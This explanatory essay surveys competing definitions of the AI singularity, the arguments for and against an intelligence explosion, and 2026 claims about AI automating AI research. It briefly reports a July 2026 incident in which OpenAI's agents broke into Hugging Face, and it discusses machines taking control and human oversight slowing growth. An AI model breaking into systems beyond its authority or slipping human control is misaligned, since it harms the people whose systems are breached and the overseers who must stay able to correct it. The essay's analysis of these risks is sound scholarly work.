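# Is the AI singularity a transfer of decision authority? Competing definitions and how they are argued

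## What do people mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period after which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes human affairs so much that earlier expectations no longer hold. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers, futurists and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have used the word to mean different things. Some mean that machines will improve machines at a runaway pace. Others mean that people will merge with their computers, that nobody can forecast past a certain date, or that a machine will become conscious. A few are mainly concerned with who ends up in charge.

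Three terms appear in nearly every version of the singularity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though researchers have no agreed test for it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. "Intelligence" in these phrases often has a technical meaning. Muehlhauser (2012), for instance, treats it as how efficiently an agent steers the world towards its preferences across many kinds of problem, or optimisation power divided by resources used, a measure that doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

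### A borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole. Gravity there is so strong that the equations for spacetime stop making sense, as the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future explains. Even light cannot get out, so nobody outside can observe what happens.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to bring the word "singularity" into discussions of technology. In the slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) drew on its meanings in mathematics and physics. He took the loss of some regularity from mathematics, and noted that nothing need become infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

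The remark about infinity answers a common dismissal. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complained that the name leads people to assume a literal mathematical singularity and then to ignore the whole idea as unphysical. The difference is easy to see in a simple growth equation that he discusses, where knowledge $X$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = gX^{\varphi}.$$

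If $\varphi = 1$, knowledge grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals and remaining finite at every date. If $\varphi > 1$, the growth rate rises more than proportionally with knowledge, and the model predicts infinite knowledge at a finite date. Sandberg does not expect this to happen. Such a model may fit growth well for a while, then stop applying near the critical date because some factor outside the equation becomes dominant.

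In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil also calls the word "singularity" a metaphor. He says he chose it because present human intelligence cannot comprehend such a radical shift, though he expects people to enhance their minds fast enough to adapt.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest statement that later writers cite is one sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with the mathematician, who had died in February 1957, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". EBSCO's encyclopaedia entry *Technological singularity* nevertheless dates von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, the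 year after his death. Ulam's sentence defines the singularity by the acceleration of technology in general and does not mention thinking machines.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The defining feature of his account is the feedback from machine intelligence to machine design.

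Vinge first applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a 1983 essay for the magazine *Omni*, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) gave the version that most people still cite. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant normal progress, whereas he held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He listed four routes to it: superhumanly intelligent computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. On the last two routes the superhuman minds would be people. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005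 or after 2030.

Vinge's essay contains at least four candidate definitions of the singularity. The first is superhumanity. Further on, Vinge names "the intellectual runaway" as the essence of the singularity, which is Good's idea and not quite the same as superhumanity. He also describes a point where old models no longer work, and a change "beyond any hope of control". Sandberg notes that Vinge used several meanings at once.

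Control had been part of the discussion since Good. Vinge quotes Good's claim that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, including the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Sandberg quotes the same passage but stops just before that condition. Vinge thought the condition was hopeless, arguing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

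Kurzweil's version is the best known outside the field, and it has shifted somewhat. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a future period, "neither utopian nor dystopian", of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In the 2024 sequel, the singularity is an event in which people merge with AI. He predicts that nanotechnology will let people add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to their brains. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and robots the size of blood cells making the connection in the late 2030s. He expects this to expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He insists in the same piece that AI "is not an alien invasion" but grows out of humanity. On this account, humans never give up decision authority, provided the merged beings still count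 as the same humans.

### Attempts to sort the meanings

By the 2000s, "singularity" had so many meanings that people who used the word professionally began to list them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, distinguished three schools of thought and attributed a core claim and a strong claim to each.

Kurzweil is the main advocate of the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let a forecaster date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a smarter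 mind would take a mind at least as smart. The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, which belongs to Good and Yudkowsky, is that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky's main observation is that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a forecast for 2099 contradicts both of the other strong claims, because the event horizon school denies that such a forecast is possible and the explosion school expects progress to depart from that trend well before then. He also argued that any further candidate needs premises and consequences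 as well as a definition to count as a thesis. He rejected one older proposal, which put the singularity at the moment of fastest technological development, because nothing followed from it.

Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cast a wider net. He found nine senses in the literature:

- A. Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
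- B. Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.
- C. Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop.
- D. Emergence of superintelligence.
- E. Prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman minds make the future unpredictable from present knowledge.
- F. Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation, for instance one in which posthumans or AIs succeed humanity.
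- G. Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes.
- H. Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- I. Infinite progress in finite time, which few people, if any, believe in.

He concluded that the three largest groupings were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. These are close to Yudkowsky's division. He added that writers also differ over whether the singularity is local or global, whether it takes hours or centuries, and whether it is an event or a long trend.

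The nine senses do not include a machine becoming self-aware. They also do not include a transfer of decisions, at least under that name, though sense F comes close. Sandberg pairs senses F and D with a small model he calls linear takeover, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, $Y(t) = a + bt$, from a very low start. The machines overtake people without accelerating, but the overtaking looks like a sudden jump because people notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it. The model is only a sketch, and Sandberg traces the idea to Yudkowsky, but it shows that one kind of mind could overtake another without an intelligence explosion.

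In the same Transpolitica chapter that quotes Vinge's *Omni* essay, the futurist David Wood tries to combine the pieces into a single definition. He defines the singularity as an unprecedented, radical break in human history that is triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, takes place within about a decade, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. For the idea of unpredictability, he draws on the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 of "singular points" where an influence too small to measure produces an enormous result, as when a spark sets a forest on fire.

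Wood then describes three rival usages. Singularity University, a teaching organisation, uses the word for almost any rapid disruption of an industry, such as digital photography displacing film. The second usage concerns which intelligent species is dominant. After the singularity, the fate of humans would depend on what AIs do, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. Wood quotes the computer scientist Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The third usage defines the singularity as the moment an AI becomes self-aware. Transpolitica calls this "unhelpful", on the grounds that the dangers and opportunities come from greater capability and do not depend on conscious thoughts or feelings.

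Wood's view is probably the closest the older literature comes to the slogan that the singularity is a matter of authority and not of self-awareness. It is still some way from that slogan, because Wood replaces consciousness with superior intelligence rather than authority.

### The word in 2026

For most of its history the singularity was a forecast, but in 2026 several heads of AI companies began to speak of it in the present tense. The Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected their statements in August. Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity was under way, and in August he repeated, "We are in the Singularity." Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei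 of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

Axios defined the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, which is roughly Yudkowsky's third school. The same article reports that the industry has not reached full recursive self-improvement, because people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Two of those three jobs consist largely of making decisions. So even if the singularity is defined by machine intelligence, reaching it would partly require machines to take over decisions that people now make.

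In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of these executives had defined the term, not even Altman in his essay on the subject. As far as Marcus knew, he was the only person who had asked them to. He then tried several definitions and concluded that the world in 2026 met none of them.

Kurzweil's merger through brain-computer interfaces has not happened. Marcus also doubts that the future has become impossible to foresee, though he offers little beyond another critic's remark that such talk is public relations. He tests current AI against Good's definition using ten tasks that a system as good as the best humans should manage, taken from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI could do no more than two of them. Such counts go out of date quickly. Telling the Future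 reports that in September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. But Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities, and one result in mathematics, however important, does not meet it.

The definition most relevant to authority is technological growth "beyond human control". Marcus replies that people can still switch the systems off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. He discounts the best-known counterexample, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, because a person at OpenAI had launched the exercise and the usual safeguards were not running. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI has become uncontrollable, but a weaker one to the worry that people will not use the control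 they have, which he partly concedes by citing greed. On the whole, he finds Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word, and he does not expect a singularity this decade.

His complaint about definitions holds even if one disagrees with his verdicts. Altman and Musk might be right about Good's feedback loop and wrong about Kurzweil's merger, but without a definition of "singularity", no evidence could count for or against their claims.

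### Three definitions

Rapid change and an unpredictable future, two of the older senses of "singularity", do little to separate one theory from another because almost any version of the singularity could lead to them. They work better as symptoms than as definitions. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines is a distinct idea, but it concerns what people will become more than what machines will do. Three of the remaining senses differ on which thing has to change, and in what way, before the word applies.

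The explosion definition of the singularity is a runaway rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. It has the clearest history, from Good through Yudkowsky, and executives in 2026 usually seem to mean something like it.

Under the awareness definition, the singularity is the moment a machine becomes conscious or self-aware. Neither Yudkowsky nor Sandberg lists this definition. It now appears mostly in popular accounts, and EBSCO still discusses self-aware AI under the heading of the singularity.

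Under the authority definition, the singularity is the transfer of consequential decisions from people to machines. The definition has no single author, but several writers came close to it independently. Turing expected machines to take control, and Vinge denied that they would remain tools. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the fear that AI systems "may end the era of human control on planet Earth". Turing and Vinge, though, treat the loss of control as a consequence of machines becoming cleverer than people, whereas the authority definition treats the loss itself as the singularity. It does not require the machine to be conscious, or even cleverer than the people it replaces, and it applies equally whether they gave the decisions away, lost them through inattention or lost them in a conflict.

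## How is an intelligence explosion supposed to work?

The usual argument for expecting an intelligence explosion is short and philosophical, and doesn't depend on data about actual machines. It makes a feedback loop plausible, but whether the loop accelerates or dies out depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Much of the serious disagreement is about how large that effect is.

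### Good's argument

I. J. Good (1962) supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought they could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

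The version that everyone cites is in Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many writers date to 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Taken step by step, the argument runs as follows:

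1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any human can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It out-designs people, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to that machine's successor, so machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.
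6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good left step 4 implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that a machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better machine than any that people can design. Since people designed that machine, it can design one better than itself.

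Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute because Good included machine design in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Someone might deny that such a machine is possible, but not that it would be good at designing machines. Step 5 is weaker because, even if every machine can build a better one, the argument so far doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build.

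The proviso about docility applies only to step 6. Good stated without conditions that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. He made human control a condition only for people being able to stop inventing. This condition is odd because people would rely on the machine's own advice about how to control it. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the point. Chalmers quotes the passage but leaves the proviso out.

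### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

Chalmers wanted opponents to see exactly which claim they would have to deny. By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

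1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these loose periods because earlier forecasters had been bolder. Yudkowsky, for instance, expected in 1996 that a singularity would happen by 2021. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

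He defends the premise that AI will exist by arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He also argues that the brain appears to be a machine, which a close enough simulation could reproduce. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether the machine is conscious.

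The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers also counts brains with implants as artificial, so Kurzweil's merger of people and machines could start an explosion too, though Chalmers suspects that the biological core would soon hold it back.

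Chalmers uses Good's loop to argue for the step from AI+ to AI++. The first AI+ exceeds its creator by some margin. If every system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least that margin, enough generations will lead to AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

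Whether an explosion occurs depends heavily on the thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence exceeds 100 times its starting value after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting value. Chalmers raises the halving case himself and regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

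The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers avoids defining it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Situational defeaters include wars, accidents and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include a lack of interest in building more intelligent machines and active efforts to prevent anyone from doing so. An AI+ might also decline to build its successor, perhaps because it sees that doing so is against its interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

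### The growth equation

Chalmers's generations come without dates. To turn them into a forecast, one needs a rate, and the simplest model is the equation that Sandberg applied to knowledge, now applied to machine capability:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^{k}.$$

Here $I$ is capability, $c$ sets the initial pace, and $k$ measures how strongly capability increases its own growth rate. Let $I = 1$ at the start and $c = 1$ per year, so that capability initially grows at the same rate for every $k$ and only the feedback differs.

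| $k$ | Solution | $I$ after one year | $I$ after five years | Time to reach $I$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $(1 + t/2)^2$ | 2.25 | about 12 | about 2,000 years |
| 1 | $e^t$ | about 2.7 | about 148 | about 14 years |
| 1.5 | $1/(1 - t/2)^2$ | 4 | none: infinite at year two | just under 2 years |

Doubling times explain the differences. With $k = 0.5$, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With $k = 1$, every doubling takes a little over eight months. With $k = 1.5$, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so the first three take about seven months, five months and three and a half months, and infinitely many fit into two years.

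Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which Chalmers quotes, has the same form. If computing speed doubles every two years of work, and computers do the work, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. This corresponds to $k = 2$. Chalmers calls it a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a machine can think faster without thinking better, although the two explosions would reinforce each other.

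Of the three cases, only $k = 1.5$ is a mathematical singularity. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that many believers in the technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. Even faster-than-exponential growth need not produce a singularity. Kendiukhov gives an example in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) in which the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability. Capability then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which becomes enormous but is still finite at any given time.

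Kendiukhov also shows how such models yield dates. In his basic model, human engineers improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it matches them. AI then takes over as the engineer, and $k$ jumps from 1 to 2. He uses processor performance as a proxy for intelligence and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that humans start out a hundred times ahead. AI then catches up in about ten years, and its intelligence becomes infinite about two years later. Making the human lead ten times larger delays the singularity by less than five years. But this stability comes from the assumed exponent, since Kendiukhov's general formula gives no singularity if $k$ stays at 1. He offers the figures only as an illustration.

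Physical limits would stop capability from following the equation all the way to infinity, and how much this matters depends on how high the limits are. With $k = 1.5$ and a ceiling at a million times the starting level, capability that followed the equation until then would hit the ceiling about 18 hours before the end of year two, so growth would still be almost as sudden. With a ceiling at four times the starting level, growth would stop after one year, and nobody would call that an explosion. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limits. This is reasonable, since nothing much would have made evolution stop there, but it doesn't show how far above human thinking the limits are.

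Growth can also slow long before it reaches physical limits. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that world population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known 1960 model that extended this trend, population became infinite in 2026. The United Nations instead projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A period of accelerating growth is therefore poor evidence that the acceleration will last, and an intelligence explosion needs it to last across several orders of magnitude.

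### Software, chip design and chip production

A single exponent combines at least three feedback loops, which the research organisation Forethought distinguished in 2025. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, which make the next systems more capable on the same chips. In the chip-design loop, AI systems design chips that do more computation per dollar or per unit of energy. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and the machinery they direct build more factories and power stations, so the stock of chips grows.

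The loops differ in how much physical work must be done before a gain arrives. A laboratory can start using a better algorithm almost at once. A better chip design brings no gain until a factory makes the chips, and a larger supply of chips requires building the factory first. Thorstad says that improving hardware involves mining materials, constructing plants, making capital equipment, and generating and distributing large amounts of energy. He accepts that people may well speed these up, but not that they could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. The software loop is therefore the natural candidate for a sudden explosion, though it has to run on the chips that already exist.

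Those chips are a possible bottleneck, because AI researchers need them to run experiments as well as to think. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for thinking and programming and one for an experiment on a fixed set of chips. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the project would still take one week, so research would be only ten times faster. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, makes the same point about algorithms: if only nine-tenths of a process can speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

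The effect on $k$ can be large. Suppose each project raises capability by a fixed percentage. While thinking takes up nearly all the time, doubling capability doubles both the number of projects per year and the absolute size of each gain, so $k$ is close to 2. Once the experiment takes up nearly all the time, faster thinking no longer adds projects, and $k$ drops to 1. If the percentage gain per project is also shrinking, $k$ falls below 1. Scarce experiment time could therefore turn a finite-time singularity into exponential growth, or something slower, even if machine intelligence has no upper limit.

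More efficient algorithms ease the bottleneck by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and more intelligent researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. The hardware loops would eventually supply more chips. None of this is certain to be enough, so anyone arguing for a software explosion has to show that research can keep speeding up while the number of chips barely grows.

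### Do improvements get harder to find?

The best-documented objection is that research gets harder. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easiest fish first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Semiconductor research productivity fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years by using vastly more labour and money. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries would be gone no matter who did the research.

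Thorstad is surely right that ideas get harder to find. But the semiconductor figures also show steady exponential progress for four decades while research productivity collapsed, because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. In an intelligence explosion, AI supplies the effort, so effort grows along with capability. The outcome then depends on whether capability rises faster than the effort needed for each further percentage gain. If it does, $k$ stays above 1. If the two rise at the same rate, $k$ equals 1, and if the effort needed rises faster, $k$ falls below 1. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Thorstad argues that even a slight decline in productivity greatly slows progress when compounded over many cycles, but the research effort compounds too.

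Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the singularity hypothesis build diminishing research productivity into their models. One of them, Tom Davidson of Forethought, has since replied to him with a co-author in *Rebooting the singularity*. They cite evidence from machine learning that strong growth is plausible, and model the conditions under which it would occur. They also distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version has better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for safety. This seems a fair reply to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence, because that demand is most compelling against growth through many orders of magnitude, and much less growth could still matter a great deal.

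Their model assumes that research effort grows in proportion to computing power. A reader of the draft objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two researchers, because the copies have the same training and blind spots. The reader said a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would be a "groupthink factory". Davidson's co-author answered that copies can retrain and come up with new ideas, and that hiring ordinary engineers has a problem too, since each new recruit tends to be less talented than the last. The reader accepted that a few copies might add output roughly in proportion, but not that a great many would. The exchange did not settle how quickly the value of extra copies falls, which partly determines $k$.

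Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to measure intelligence by hardware. But the chess and Go results are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they look, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning.

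### Does greater intelligence make a better designer?

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. He wrote in 2016 that better speech recognition, for example, had not led to better deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), and that every improvement to the learning algorithms had come from human effort. People also find it much easier to get better at one task than at learning in general, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century.

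Walsh's objection is decisive against a system that recognises speech. It is weaker against Good's machine, which by definition surpasses people at everything, including research on learning algorithms. Walsh may still be right that progress toward such a machine is slow and that people will have to do most of the work by hand. Measurements are needed to determine how far his description of 2016 still holds.

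Chalmers's own evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it cannot show that the same returns would continue through many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so design ability did not track intelligence even in Chalmers's example. Thorstad's argument is stronger on this point, but it shows only that the thesis is unproven, not that it is false.

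Some of Walsh's other arguments are narrower. He adapts a remark of Vinge's to say that a faster-thinking dog still won't play chess. This is an objection to relying on speed alone, but Chalmers does not treat extra speed as extra intelligence. Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, when it is only one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. The human level matters in Good's argument because humans are the designers the machine must beat. Chalmers agrees that the loop could in principle start lower, with any system able to improve itself. Walsh adds that nobody has shown that people are intelligent enough to start the loop at all. Chalmers offers only what he calls a prima facie case that they are.

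Walsh's last argument comes from computer science. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance of them, and others need so many steps that exponential growth in computing power would not be enough. Muehlhauser, answering a similar objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, says that an explosion requires only that machines vastly outperform humans, who face the same limits. This reply works unless improving AI is itself intractable, which nobody has shown either way. Walsh still expected superhuman AI, predicting in 2016 that it would arrive within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that it would come through runaway growth.

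### Intelligence may not be one quantity

The growth equation treats capability as a single number. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence and cites a list of 71. He proposes a space of possible intelligences instead of a single definition. An agent might choose well in the moment without learning over its lifetime, or do both and still lack language, feelings or the ability to work with others. Two systems at different places in such a space may have no overall ranking.

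Even if intelligence could be measured by a single number, whether its growth counts as an explosion can depend on the scale. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures the logarithm of intelligence. Taking the logarithm does not remove the explosion when $k = 1.5$, because the logarithm of capability also becomes infinite at year two. Chalmers accepts that the choice of scale is a problem and asks only for one that fits the ordinary sense of "far more intelligent".

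His more interesting answer to the worry about definitions is to remove intelligence from the argument, so that general intelligence is not required. He starts with any capacity $G$ that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming ability might be one. He then supposes that large enough increases in $G$ bring increases in some other capacity $H$ that people care about, such as the ability to do science. If people can create systems with more $G$ than they have themselves, then absent defeaters, both $G$ and $H$ will explode.

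The reformulation makes the argument more secure but narrows its conclusion. Chalmers grants that which capacities rise together is an open question. He thinks science is more likely than happiness to explode along with design ability, and he suspects that wisdom may correlate poorly with some measures of intelligence. An explosion could therefore leave machines far better than people at programming but only modestly better, or no better, at judging a political dispute.

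### Who decides while capability grows?

None of the premises specifies who makes the decisions. In Good's 1962 version, people ask the machine to design its successor, while in the later version the machine is able to do so. Capability could follow the same curve whether a government approves each new generation or the machines start the next project themselves. Chalmers lists the ability to take over the world among the capacities that might explode, but having that ability doesn't mean a machine will decide to use it, let alone that it has the right to.

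Chalmers's version allows for human choice through the phrase "absent defeaters", since a decision not to build AI+ is a motivational defeater. The argument describes what follows if nobody makes that decision or nobody enforces it. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent AI+. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. On that view, people would still have the authority to stop but would choose not to use it.

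Chalmers turns to control only after he has finished the argument for an explosion. He considers AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own, but he expects that option to be unstable in the long run, so he also looks at ways to shape what the machines value. In a world with AI++ systems, he writes, the systems' values may largely determine what happens. Thorstad includes the loss of control in the hypothesis he attacks, which ends with human destiny "firmly in control of artificial agents". That outcome follows from growth in machine intelligence only if whoever is most capable ends up in charge.

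Keeping humans in control would limit the speed of growth. Suppose that people review every doubling of capability and that each review takes a month. With $k = 1.5$, the research for the seventh doubling takes less than a month, so from then on the review is the slowest step. Growth is then limited to at most one doubling a month, and infinitely many doublings no longer fit into two years. This is still extremely fast, but it is exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense. For a finite-time singularity, people would have to shorten their reviews without limit, approve the whole process in advance, or stop reviewing.

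## Has an intelligence explosion begun?

By November 2026, AI was doing a large part of the research at the companies that build it, and at one of them, Anthropic, progress was running about twice as fast as before. Nobody had shown that this speed-up was causing further speed-up, which an intelligence explosion requires. In August, industry leaders told Axios that the threshold had been reached, but their claim went beyond what anyone had measured.

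### What would count as evidence

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up research by enough to keep shortening the doubling time. Growth with a constant doubling time, however fast, is therefore not evidence of one. Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research, such as bigger budgets or a new way of training models. Even an acceleration caused by AI can stop. If a tool makes researchers twice as productive and then stops improving, progress settles at a faster but steady rate.

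Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), call this condition self-sustaining acceleration. It holds if AI systems can keep progress accelerating even when human labour, computing power for training and all other outside inputs stop growing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues treat the condition as necessary for a software-driven explosion. They define an intelligence explosion more strictly, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concede that nobody has yet turned this definition into a precise test. Doubling the speed of research clearly falls short of it, though, since that only compresses two years of advances into one.

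### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

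Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A constant bias in those ratings wouldn't produce such a steep rise, but a change in how the models rate could. The larger problem is that the index measures who does the work, not how quickly the work leads to better models. Claude's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review then became the new constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one step of a process exposes the next slowest.

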